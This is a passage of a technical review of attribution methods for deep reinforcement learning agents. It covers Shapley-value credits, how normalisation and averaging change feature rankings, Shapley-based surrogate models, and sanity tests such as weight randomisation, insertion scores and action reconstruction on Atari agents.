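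Errors accumulate, since a network that learns from estimated coalition values is less accurate than one that learns from exact values. Beechey and Şimşek avoided the first network for behaviour and prediction by drawing a single matching state at random each time they needed a coalition value. In the small game, this halved the training time and matched the accuracy of exact coalition values. But this shortcut requires a record that contains matching states, and in a world with continuous variables, such as the robot's battery level and bearing, almost no two recorded states share exactly the same value. They name the frequency of visits to states as the main obstacle to using FastSVERL in continuous worlds.

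The credits can also go out of date while an agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the DQN. When they updated these networks only once or twice for each update of the agent, the error in the prediction credits rose sharply as the agent's play improved. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed relatively low.

A larger version of the game, with 15 variables and more than 100,000 states, is the practical limit for checking behaviour and prediction credits against exact values. Exact outcome credits are already impractical to compute at that size. Beechey and Şimşek then moved to games with 24, 30 and 36 variables, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Over 10 runs at each size, the behaviour networks converged after similar amounts of training, about 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the coalition values and 0.7 to 0.8 million for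 the credits.

Convergence means that the training error stopped falling, and Beechey and Şimşek state that this doesn't measure accuracy. The network for the coalition values should never reach zero error, because it is learning averages. The network for the credits learns from those estimates, so it could fit them closely and reproduce their errors. For outcomes, the final training error rose from 0.16 with 24 variables to 0.76 with 36. Without exact values, we can't tell whether the credits got worse. The higher error doesn't necessarily mean that they did, because the range of possible returns grows with the number of guesses, and credits that simply add up can't match every coalition value when variables interact.

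Beechey and Şimşek illustrate their explanations with one position from the largest game. The code has four letters, each A, B or C. The agent has guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and is about to guess CCCB. The second, third and fourth guesses get most of the credit, while the first gets almost none. They consider this sensible because the later guesses show that the code contains one B and three Cs, which in their view makes the first guess redundant.

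Under the rules of the game, however, the first guess is needed to identify the code. The later guesses rule out a B in the first or second place, which leaves CCBC and CCCB. The clue for the first guess was one letter in the right place and none misplaced, and only CCCB fits. The near-zero credit could be an approximation error, or it could result from conditional fill-in. The agent chose its later guesses in response to the first clue, so those guesses may reveal what the clue was. Exact values would settle the question, but with 36 variables they would require evaluating nearly 69 billion coalitions for this one position.

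## Normalisation, and the step from single states to a global ranking

To find which variables matter to an agent overall, analysts combine the credits from many states into one ranking, since credits for one state, such as a single position in Mastermind, are not enough. They often also rescale the inputs, the rewards or the credits. How they combine and rescale can reverse a ranking even when every credit is exact.

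### Units and rewards

Suppose a robot's Q-value rises by 2 for every metre per second of speed and by 1 for every metre of clearance from a wall. Speed ranks first by plain gradient. If an engineer switches the speed input to kilometres per hour and adjusts the network's weights to match, every Q-value stays the same, but the slope for speed shrinks by a factor of 3.6, to about 0.56, so clearance now ranks first.

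Gradient times input doesn't have this problem, because the input grows by the same factor as the slope shrinks. A speed of 5 metres per second gets a credit of 5 × 2 = 10, and the same speed in kilometres per hour gets 18 × 0.556, which is also 10. The credit still depends on where the scale puts zero, because the method uses zero as its baseline. With a slope of 1 per degree, a temperature of 20 °C gets a credit of 20, but the same temperature in kelvin gets 293. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same credit on both scales, as long as the analyst converts the baseline too.

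Engineers often standardise inputs before training by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A slope then measures the effect of one standard deviation instead of one unit, which makes variables with different units easier to compare. However, the standard deviation depends on which states the engineer recorded. If the robot always recharges early, its battery level hardly varies, so one standard deviation is a tiny change and the battery gets a small slope, even if a flat battery would be a serious failure.

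Shapley credits scale with the rewards. By the linearity axiom, multiplying every Q-value by 10 multiplies every credit by 10. The ranking of features within one agent stays the same, but an agent whose battery gets a credit of 40 doesn't necessarily depend on its battery more than one whose battery gets 4.

Reward clipping, by contrast, changes the ratios between rewards. Like the original DQN experiments, *ReShap* trained its Atari agents on rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1 according to their sign. If a game awards 10 points for a pellet and 100 for a fruit, both are worth 1 after clipping, so both can get the same credit for a Q-value. That is correct for the clipped rewards but misleading about the score. Later rescaling cannot recover the original ratio because the network never received it.

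### Rescaling the credits within a state

A heat map has a fixed range of colours, so programs commonly divide each credit by the largest absolute value in the map. Credits of 10 and 5 in one map become 1 and 0.5, while credits of 0.1 and 0.3 in another become 0.33 and 1. The two maps look equally strong, although the largest credit in the second is 3 percent of the largest in the first.

Normalisation would be badly misleading for one agent in *ReShap*. This agent, trained with the actor-critic method A2C, chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pac-Man. Its credits are negligible, as they should be when no variable changes the action. The chart's caption includes a reminder to note the axis scale, because someone who looked only at the bar heights could conclude that this agent had important features too.

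Scaling can also make two explanations appear to match. Beechey and colleagues (2025) scaled the credits in their figures for the two-letter Mastermind game to lie between −1 and 1. They describe the behaviour and prediction credits for the empty board, where the agent guesses AA, as equal in magnitude and opposite in sign, but the rules of the game imply that the magnitudes differ before scaling. Half of all the agent's guesses are first guesses, so seeing the whole board raises the probability of AA from 0.5 to 1, and the behaviour credits add up to 0.5. The expected return is −1 at the start and −0.625 on average over the states the agent visits, so the prediction credits add up to −0.375. The match appears to come from the scaling, and in any case the two sets of credits have different units.

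Another common choice is to divide each credit by the total for its state:

share of input i = |φᵢ| / (the sum of |φⱼ| over all inputs j)

For the robot's Q(Right), with credits of 4 and 0.5, the battery's share is 89 percent and the bearing's is 11 percent. Shares add up to 100 percent, so they don't show how much credit there was to divide. The absolute values are necessary because positive and negative credits can nearly cancel. With credits of 5 and −4.9, the signed total is 0.1, and dividing by it would give shares of 5,000 and −4,900 percent. If all the credits are zero, as they are for the outcome in Gridworld-A, the shares are undefined. The analyst then has to drop the state or count its shares as zero, and this choice can change the average over many states.

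### Normalising across actions

Each input to a DQN has one credit per action, so an analyst can also rescale across the actions. In the state b = 1, d = 0.5, the battery's credit is 4 for both Left and Right, while the bearing's is −0.5 for Left and 0.5 for Right. Dividing each absolute credit by the sum of that variable's absolute credits over the two actions gives 50 percent in every case. This hides both the eightfold difference in size between the two variables' credits and the fact that only the bearing distinguishes the actions.

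Subtracting each variable's mean credit over the actions works better. The battery then gets 0 for both actions, and the bearing keeps its credits of −0.5 and 0.5. This is equivalent to attributing each Q-value minus the mean Q-value. If each action's map were then scaled separately, an action whose Q-value hardly depends on the state would again get a map as vivid as the others.

Some studies avoid the separate outputs by attributing the number of the chosen action. Beechey and colleagues object that, with discrete actions, averaging these numbers over hidden variables can give a result that matches no action. The average can also be the number of the wrong action. In the game LunarLander, action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 fires the main engine and 3 fires the right engine. If the agent does nothing in half of the matching states and fires the main engine in the other half,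 the average is 1, the number of the left engine. Renumbering the engines would change the credits without changing the agent. These problems don't arise with two actions numbered 0 and 1, because the average is then the probability of action 1.

### One set of credits, two rankings

The choice between raw credits and shares can affect which variable ranks first. Suppose an agent visits three states equally often, and two variables, x and y, have the following credits.

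| State | Credit of x | Credit of y | Share of x | Share of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 75% |
| Mean | 3.4 | 1.87 | 39% | 61% |

Ranking by mean credit puts x first, while ranking by mean share puts y first. State 1 dominates the mean credit because its credit values are so large, whereas every state counts equally towards the mean share.

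If state 1 makes up a fraction p of visits, x has the higher mean credit when p is above 3.8 percent, but the higher mean share only when p is above 60 percent. The two rankings disagree for every p between these values, however much data is collected.

Each ranking suits a different purpose. Suppose the credits divide an action gap whose baseline value is zero, so that the gap is 15 in state 1 and 0.4 in the other two. An operator who wants to avoid large losses in return should care most about state 1, where choosing the other action would reduce the return far more. Someone who wants to predict the agent's next action has less reason to favour state 1, because a greedy policy picks the higher-valued action whether the gap is 0.4 or 15.

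### Averaging over many states

The simplest global summary is the signed mean, but for many attributions it is zero for every variable. Beechey and colleagues prove this for behaviour and prediction credits averaged over the states the agent visits. They attribute the result to the efficiency axiom, which by itself shows only that the means of all the variables add up to zero. The rest follows from conditional fill-in. Averaging a target over the states that match some visible values, and then averaging the results over all visits, gives the target's overall mean:

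mean of v(C) = mean of the target, for every coalition C

Revealing another variable therefore adds nothing on average, whichever variables are already visible. In Gridworld-A, for example, y has a prediction credit of −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the middle row, and the agent visits the two rows equally often.

The result for behaviour applies to one fixed action. If the robot's goal is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the bearing's credit for the probability of turning right is 0.5 when the robot turns right and −0.5 when it turns left, so the mean is 0. If the analyst instead records the credit for whichever action the robot chose, the credit is 0.5 in every state, and the mean is also 0.5. Outcome credits can also have nonzero means.

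Most rankings average the absolute values of the credits across states, so that positive and negative credits don't cancel. Suppose the robot's battery level b and bearing d are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. With a zero baseline, the credits for Q(Right) are 4b and d, and their mean absolute values are 2 and 0.5. The battery therefore gets 80 percent of the total, although it never affects the choice between Left and Right. Averaging over more states doesn't help, because that choice depends on the action gap, Q(Right) − Q(Left) = 2d, and not on Q(Right) alone. If the gap is attributed instead, the battery gets 0 percent and the bearing gets 100 percent.

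Beechey and colleagues (2023) also describe a global measure from supervised learning that attributes the improvement in a model's accuracy instead of its output. If the robot's true returns match Q(Right) and the analyst measures accuracy by squared error, the battery gets 94 percent of the credit, because squaring turns a ratio of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. This figure measures how much the battery helps forecast returns, and again the analyst can't infer anything about the turn from it.

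A mean absolute value also does not show how a variable's credit is spread across states. A collision sensor with a credit of 10 in 1 percent of states and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.1, and so does a clock with a credit of 0.1 in every state. Reporting the largest credits alongside the mean would distinguish the two.

Sampling error is another problem for mean absolute values, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. If a variable's true credit is always 0 but the estimates vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean absolute value is about 0.08. Using more samples for each state reduces this value, but adding more states doesn't.

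### Which states count

An average over states depends on which states are included and how each is weighted. Beechey and colleagues recommend weighting states by how often the agent visits them. They warn that using only initial states overemphasises the start, especially in tasks with no natural end. In Gridworld-A, every episode starts in the bottom row, so the signed mean of y's prediction credits is −0.5 over initial states and 0 over visited ones.

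Weighting states by visits biases the ranking towards states where the agent spends a lot of time. If a robot waits at its dock for most of the day, its ranking will mostly describe waiting. Drawing states uniformly avoids this but gives weight to states the agent rarely or never reaches. This is a particular problem for Beechey and Şimşek's method, because its explanation networks train on visited states and its accuracy proof covers only states the agent has some chance of visiting.

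The effect of the baseline on the global ranking can depend on which states are averaged. Suppose the robot always recharges early, so that b is uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. With a zero baseline, the battery's mean absolute credit for Q(Right) is 3.6, or 88 percent of the total. If the analyst instead takes the baseline from the same recorded states, where the mean battery level is 0.9, this credit falls to 0.2, or 29 percent. The bearing's mean absolute credit is 0.5 in both cases, so it ranks first with the second baseline.

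A DQN's replay memory is a convenient source of states, but many of them come from earlier versions of the policy. Attributions averaged over the memory can therefore reflect situations that the trained agent has learned to avoid.

### Local harm and global benefit in Gridworld-B

A variable can harm an agent in one state and help it overall. Beechey and colleagues show this in Gridworld-B, where the best action is East in state 1 and North in every other state. The state variables are the coordinates x and y, and the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability.

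In state 1, both variables have positive local outcome credits because they help the agent choose East, and x gets exactly twice as much credit as y. In states 3 and 4, either variable alone is enough to identify North as the best action. Both get small, equal credits there, because North is the likely choice even with no information. In state 2, x has a positive credit and y has a negative one. State 2 has the same y as state 1, so an agent that sees only y is more likely to go East, which is the wrong way.

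The global calculation does not average these local credits. It instead hides the same variables in every state, not just in one, and measures the return of the resulting policy:

v(C) = the expected return from s when the agent sees only the variables in C, in every state

The Shapley formula turns these values into credits for each starting point s, and averaging those credits over visited states gives the global credits. In Gridworld-B, the global credits are 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. An engineer who looked only at state 2 might want to remove y, but its global credit is substantial and positive.

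Yet the agent doesn't need y at all. In each of the four states that the optimal agent visits, x alone is enough to identify the best action. An agent that sees only x therefore follows the best route and earns the full return. The global credit of y averages its gains before and after x is visible:

0.64 = ½ × 1.28 + ½ × 0

Revealing y is worth 1.28 on average to an agent that knows neither coordinate, but nothing to an agent that already knows x. A global credit thus measures a variable's average value over all coalitions, including those that would never occur in practice. To find out whether an agent can do without a sensor, an engineer should compare the agent's return with all sensors to its return with all but that one.

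### Surrogates built on Shapley values

A global ranking doesn't show how an agent combines its variables. Some researchers therefore train a surrogate, a simpler model (such as a formula or a decision tree) that imitates the agent's actions. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) build surrogates from Shapley values in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, using a method that Qian and Zhao later call SILVER.

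SILVER first calculates the credits of all the variables in each recorded state and treats them as a vector. A clustering algorithm divides the vectors into as many groups as there are actions. For each pair of groups, the method looks for vectors about equally far from the two centres, which should belong to states where the agent is close to switching actions. It looks up the original states and fits a linear formula to them. For a DQN that plays CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the formula is

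f = −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018

Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and a dot over either symbol marks its speed. The surrogate pushes the cart left if f is positive and right otherwise.

If the credits divide up the action number, as they do in a proof in the paper, the efficiency property means they sum to the chosen action's number minus a constant. Each vector's sum then identifies the agent's action, so grouping the vectors by action is not strong evidence that the individual credits are informative.

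Li and colleagues tested their surrogates over 10 episodes per task. In CartPole, the surrogates for the DQN agent and for two actor-critic agents, PPO and A2C, all earned the maximum return of 500. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the surrogates for PPO and A2C did better than the original agents, while the one for DQN did slightly worse.

The MountainCar formulas show why units matter. The PPO formula is f = 0.35x − ẋ − 0.3. In the standard version, x ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and ẋ from −0.07 to 0.07, so f is negative in every state and the surrogate would always push right, which doesn't get the car up the hill. The A2C formula has the same problem. Either these formulas apply to rescaled inputs or they contain a mistake, and a reader can't reproduce the reported returns without knowing which.

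Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to Atari games, using a network to compress the frames into 16 features with no obvious meaning. With more than two actions, a state can lie near several groups at once, so they labelled each boundary state with the action the trained agent would take there. Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, which make 36 pairs of groups, so the surrogate learns from only 36 boundary states. RoadRunner has 18 actions and 153 boundary states.

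Qian and Zhao measured both return and fidelity, the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. The two measures can diverge. A logistic regression for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man had a fidelity of 82.9 percent but performed poorly, whereas a decision tree for the DQN in RoadRunner had a fidelity of only 54.7 percent but outperformed the original agent. Although the tree may play well, it explains the DQN poorly because it chooses a different action in almost half the states.

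*ReShap* drops the boundary points and trains each surrogate on all recorded states, labelled with the agent's own actions. It still calculates Shapley values, but only to describe the agent. Because the surrogates are fitted without these values, a successful surrogate is not evidence that the values are right.

In its LunarLander results for the DQN, higher fidelity again did not bring higher return. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0 percent of states but earned only 45.6 percent of the network's return. A logistic regression matched the network in 73.0 percent of states and earned 198.4 percent of its return. Fidelity counts all wrong actions equally, but one near the ground can crash the lander, while many others make no difference. The returns are also normalised, because each is given as a percentage of the original agent's return. *ReShap* describes the DQN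 as one of the weaker LunarLander agents, so 198.4 percent of its return could be less than the 99.1 percent of PPO's return that the logistic regression earned for that agent.

Perfect fidelity can be just as uninformative. The A2C agent always chose the same action in Ms. Pac-Man, so its decision tree is a single leaf with that action. The tree matches the agent on every recorded state without using any feature, and therefore gives no information about what the agent would do in other situations.

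The surrogates can also contradict the ranking. For the LunarLander DQN, vertical speed has the highest mean absolute Shapley value, but in the linear surrogate it has the smallest coefficient of all eight variables, at −0.0293. This could be because the coefficients depend on the variables' units, or because this surrogate predicts the action's number. A fast descent might make the agent switch from either side engine to the main one, but the side engines are numbered 1 and 3 and the main engine is numbered 2, so these switches could cancel out in a linear fit. The linear surrogate also performed very poorly, with −1,471 percent of the DQN's return, so its coefficients are weak evidence against the Shapley ranking.

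A surrogate with high fidelity and a similar return may still use different variables from the network. For example, the robot's two charge sensors always agree in ordinary runs of the agent. If the network uses only the main sensor, a tree that uses only the backup can still copy every action in the recorded states. The difference would appear only when the sensors disagreed.

### What to report with a ranking

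Beechey and colleagues criticise an earlier study of traffic-signal control for applying SHAP to action probabilities without specifying the distribution of states behind the calculation. To make a ranking reproducible, an analyst should state at least the following:

- The target, including the action and any alternative action, and whether the action stays fixed or is the one the agent chose in each state.
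- The attribution method, with its software version, number of samples and random seeds.
- The baseline and fill-in rule, and the states that supply the replacement values.
- The units of the inputs, any standardisation, and any scaling or clipping of the rewards.
- The source of the states in the average: which version of the policy produced them, how often it acted at random, how many episodes and states it covered, and how much weight each state gets.
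- Any rescaling within states or across actions, and how the analyst handled states whose credits are all zero.
- The summary rule, such as the signed mean or the mean absolute value, and how much the ranking varies between samples and between separately trained agents.

A complete statement for the robot fits in a few lines: "The battery has 80 percent of the mean absolute credit for Q(Right). We calculated exact Shapley values with a baseline of b = d = 0, without rescaling the inputs, rewards or credits. We averaged over equally weighted states, where b and d are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For Q(Right) − Q(Left), the battery's share is 0 percent."

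## Tests on trained networks: randomised weights, restored inputs and reconstructed actions

A feature ranking can fail to match what the network responds to even when the analyst reports every setting used to produce it. An Atari game has too many states for a program to list them all and compute exact credits for comparison, so researchers test attributions of trained networks indirectly. They randomise the network's weights and check whether the attribution changes, restore hidden inputs in order of credit and record how the output recovers, or try to work out the agent's action from the attributions alone.

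### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if an attribution stays the same when random numbers replace the weights, which store everything the network has learned, it can't depend on what the network learned. In their main test, they randomise the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on until every layer is random, and they compare the new attribution with the original at each stage. They also randomise single layers while leaving the others intact, and in a separate test they train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels.

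On image classifiers, plain gradient maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised, so the method passed the test. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a network. Such maps can look convincing because people tend to expect the important features to lie along outlines.

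A bird was still recognisable in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute credit stayed similar. But when they ranked pixels by signed credit, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern. Suppose that 90 of an image's 100 pixels are black (value 0) and that two unrelated networks have random slopes for the other ten. Multiplying slope by input gives the black pixels zero credit in both maps, so the rank correlation between the absolute credits is about 0.996 on average. If half of the ten remaining credits in each map are negative, at random positions, the correlation between the signed credits is 0 on average. Many Atari screens are mostly black, so such a map could outline the ball and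 paddles regardless of what the network had learned. The sign, which for a Q-value shows whether the ball raises or lowers the predicted return, would be wrong about half the time.

Passing the randomised-weights test proves little, because a program that seeded a random-number generator with the weights and output noise would pass. The robot's battery credit of 4 for Q(Right) would also change with the weights, but it doesn't explain the turn.

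A failure may not carry over to other data either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomisation tests depend on the images used. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed, as did the plain gradient.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André applied the test to DQNs. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and tested maps for 1,000 states from each game. They compared occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, RISE, SARFA and LIME. LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and blacks out random combinations of them. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, that predicts the network's output from which patches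 are visible, and uses that model's weights as the credits.

Most of the maps depended on the learned weights at every layer. The exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer. Using black circles instead of blur made almost no difference. The maps depended much more on the weights when the method measured the change in the chosen action's Q-value instead of the squared change in all the Q-values.

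The formula suggests why. In a standard DQN, the output layer takes weighted sums of the units below it. If the blur changes those units by a vector Δh, the Q-values change by WΔh, where W holds the output weights. For independent random weights with mean 0 and equal variance, the expected value of ‖WΔh‖² is proportional to ‖Δh‖². The squared score therefore tends to measure how much the blur changes the lower layer, regardless of the output weights. The change in a single Q-value also depends on the direction of Δh, so new weights produce a different map for that Q-value.

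LIME did well on two of the benchmark's three similarity measures. It appeared to fail on the third, which compares the edges in two maps, because all of its maps for a state use the same superpixels and so have the same edges, even if the credits are completely different.

### Restoring inputs in order of credit

An insertion test starts with every input hidden and restores them one at a time, from most credited to least. If the ranking is good, the output should rise early. The score is the area under the curve of outputs, or the average output over the steps.

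Two rankings are possible for the robot in the state b = 1, d = 0.5 when hidden inputs are set to zero. The last two columns show Q(Right) minus the mean of the two Q-values.

| Ranking | Q(Right) at each step | Average | Advantage at each step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery first | 10, 14, 14.5 | 13.0 less 0.17 = 12.83 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Bearing first | 10, 10.5, 14.5 | 11.67 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 |

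Putting the battery first gives the better score for the Q-value, and putting the bearing first gives the better score for the advantage. Each step's output is also a coalition value like those used for Shapley values, so the choice of fill-in affects these scores too.

Huber and colleagues ran four versions of the test on 1,000 states per game. They filled the hidden pixels with black or with random values, and tracked either the chosen action's Q-value divided by its value on the full screen, or its Q-value minus the mean over all actions. Each step restored 84 of the 7,056 pixel positions. The table gives the average scores with black fill-in. The LIME score in each row is the best of three versions, and the last column is for a map of random numbers.

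| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
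| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA has the highest advantage score in three of the four games, while occlusion or LIME has the highest Q-value score in all four. This fits SARFA's design, which cancels effects common to all actions. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined for Ms. Pac-Man highlighted the score display, although maps from the other methods often did. The game score helps predict the value of a state, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

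With random fill-in, the same maps did much worse. For the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map beat every method. The scores also vary widely between states. In Space Invaders, the random map scored 0.89 with a standard deviation of 4.2, which would give a standard error of about 0.13 if the 1,000 states were independent. The methods' scores range from 0.66 to 0.87, so ranking them on this result would be unwise.

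Huber and colleagues then changed how occlusion and SARFA hide pixels when they create their maps, which made a clear difference to the results for Ms. Pac-Man.

| Map | Output tracked | Black fill-in | Random fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black circles | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
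| SARFA with blur | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Changing the colour of the square can turn occlusion from the best method into one that does worse than a random map, or the reverse. Huber (2024) concludes in his later account of the benchmark, *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that none of the methods identifies the most relevant region in general. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA with black circles can show which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action, because the background is black and painting an object black removes it.

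Insertion also uses only the order of the credits, so credits of 4 and 0.5 score the same as 4 and 3.9. It gives no basis for ranking the robot's two interchangeable batteries, since restoring either one restores the full value. Most importantly, a higher output raises the score even if that output is wrong. Judging by their size, the scores seem to be average heights of the curves. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, the value for the full screen, yet occlusion averages 5.65 in Frostbite. The network must have assigned some partly restored screens several times the Q-value of the real one. Small original Q-values can also raise these averages, because the test divides by them.

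### Reconstructing the action

If an attribution explains a choice, it should be possible to work out the choice from it. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, turns this idea into a test with three steps:

1. For each feature, such as a piece of food, find the action for which its credit is highest. The feature votes for that action.
2. Count only the votes of features within a distance λ of the agent.
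3. Predict that the agent takes the action with the most votes.

The paper's score, agreement, is the fraction of states in which this prediction matches the agent's action. Chen calls it λ-alignment on the project page *Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Distance is the number of grid steps in Pac-Man, straight-line distance in Space Invaders, and one plus the number of intervening bricks in Breakout. Chen and colleagues justify the limit by showing that masking distant features in Pac-Man seldom changed the agent's action.

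The table gives the agreement at whichever λ worked best. The scores for Pac-Man use only the votes of food.

| Game | Type of agent | Occlusion | SARFA | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Pac-Man | Q-network | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Image Pac-Man | Actor-critic | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Image Pac-Man with attention | Q-network | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
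| Space Invaders | Actor-critic | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Breakout | Actor-critic | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The main text calls all of these agents DQNs, but according to the appendix, the ordinary agents for image Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout were trained with A3C, an actor-critic method. Only two of the five rows therefore concern Q-networks.

The clearest evidence comes from binary Pac-Man, where the input is a set of grids, each showing where one kind of object is. The agent has four actions, so random guessing would give an agreement of 0.25, and the gradient methods did little better. A food entry is either 0 or 1, so a slope describes a tiny change that can't happen in the game. Chen and colleagues also suspect that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do worse because they use inputs that don't correspond to real states. In the other Q-network row,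 the differences between methods are small, and occlusion and SARFA are almost equal.

The large gap between occlusion and SARFA in the table is partly due to the voting rule. When Chen and colleagues let every feature vote, with weights that fell off quickly with distance, SARFA's agreement in binary Pac-Man rose to 0.65, close to occlusion's 0.68, while the gradient methods stayed below 0.3.

Agreement can be low even when the credits are exact. Suppose one feature adds 5 to the Q-value of North, two others each add 1 to the Q-value of West, and nothing else contributes to the Q-values. The agent goes north, but the vote is two to one for West. A method that gave every feature an equal share of each Q-value would have perfect agreement, because every feature would vote for the action with the highest Q-value, but it would not show which features matter.

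Chen and colleagues also used agreement to follow a DQN's progress in binary Pac-Man, comparing agents that won 0, 8, 49 and 90 percent of 100 test matches. The agent that never won had a ghost-based agreement score close to those of the better agents, which suggests that it had learned to avoid ghosts before it learned to collect food. The score based on scared ghosts, which Pac-Man can eat for points, rose as the agents improved. This account of what the agents learned is plausible, but it assumes that the votes reflect what determined the agents' actions.

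When plenty of food was left, SARFA's votes were usually similar to occlusion's. Late in the game, when little was left, SARFA began to assign nearby food to directions other than the one the agent took. Chen and colleagues suspect that the relevance term K is the cause, but they don't know why the amount of food would affect it.

One possible cause is that the formula can give a high score to an action that looks better when the feature is removed. Suppose a piece of food to the west raises Q(West) from 0 to 8, while the other three Q-values are 0. SARFA's score for West is 0.86. For North, removing the food raises the action's share by 0.25, so Δp is −0.25, and K is 0.19. The numerator and denominator of the score are then both negative, and North gets 1.63. The food therefore counts as a vote for North, which leads away from it. If the food raises Q(West) by only 2, North's score is negative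 and the vote is correct. The error could become more common late in the game if each remaining piece of food has a larger effect. A program that sets the score to zero whenever Δp is negative would avoid this error, so the implementation would have to be checked before accepting this explanation.

### Are the masked inputs too unfamiliar?

Insertion relies on the network's output for screens it never saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness for language models. Under that definition, credits must predict the effects of changing the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Masking methods fail the second condition if the model never saw masked inputs in training.

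The DQNs in the Atari benchmark were trained on ordinary frames, and some gave a completely masked screen a higher Q-value than the original. A low insertion score could therefore mean that the map is wrong, or that the network responds erratically to partly restored screens.

A common reply is to repeat the test with several fill-ins. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several versions of the test, and their study of image classifiers prompted the benchmark to use both black and random values. If a method does well on every version, its result is less likely to come from one strange kind of input. In the benchmark, however, the versions often contradicted each other, so repeating the test revealed the problem but did not solve it.

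Training the DQN on partly masked screens would meet the condition, but the attributions would then explain a different network. Where the game allows it, a better option is to make changes that also happen in play. In binary Pac-Man, changing a food entry from 1 to 0 produces a board on which Pac-Man has eaten that piece. The board may still be unusual, but it is far more familiar to the agent than a screen of random pixels. This makes occlusion's high agreement in binary Pac-Man more credible than its insertion scores on Atari frames.

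The objection is also weaker when the analyst wants to know how the network handles broken inputs. If a camera might fail and send a black image, the engineer needs to know how the network responds to black pixels.

### Does insertion favour masking methods?

The insertion test and masking methods both hide pixels and run the network again, so a masking method could score well simply because it resembles the test. For this reason, Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test, which hides the most important pixels first. But insertion has the same problem whenever the test and the map replace hidden pixels in similar ways, as the results for black and grey squares show. Huber and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its insertion score, trying 4,918 combinations on a set of ten states. The benchmark includes no gradient methods, so it provides no evidence that masking works better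 than gradients on DQNs.

Huber responds that users should choose a fill-in that suits their question. If someone wants to know which objects' presence matters, both the map and the test can reasonably remove objects. This argument supports using a particular map, but not ranking the methods in general.

A stricter comparison would credit a method only if it beats a random map on every version of the test, including those with an unfamiliar fill-in. In this benchmark, only SARFA with blur does so in all 16 comparisons, which cover four games, two outputs and two fill-ins. RISE beats the random map in 14, failing only for the advantage with random fill-in in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Some of SARFA's margins are small, such as 0.62 against 0.53 for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man with black fill-in, and Huber and colleagues added the blur version only after seeing the first results. Still, blur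 differs from both of the test's fill-ins, so SARFA's success is harder to attribute to a close match with the test.

Action reconstruction offers partly independent evidence because it compares predicted actions with those the agent takes in unaltered states. Occlusion's lead over gradient methods in binary Pac-Man therefore can't come from occlusion and the test replacing removed features with the same values.

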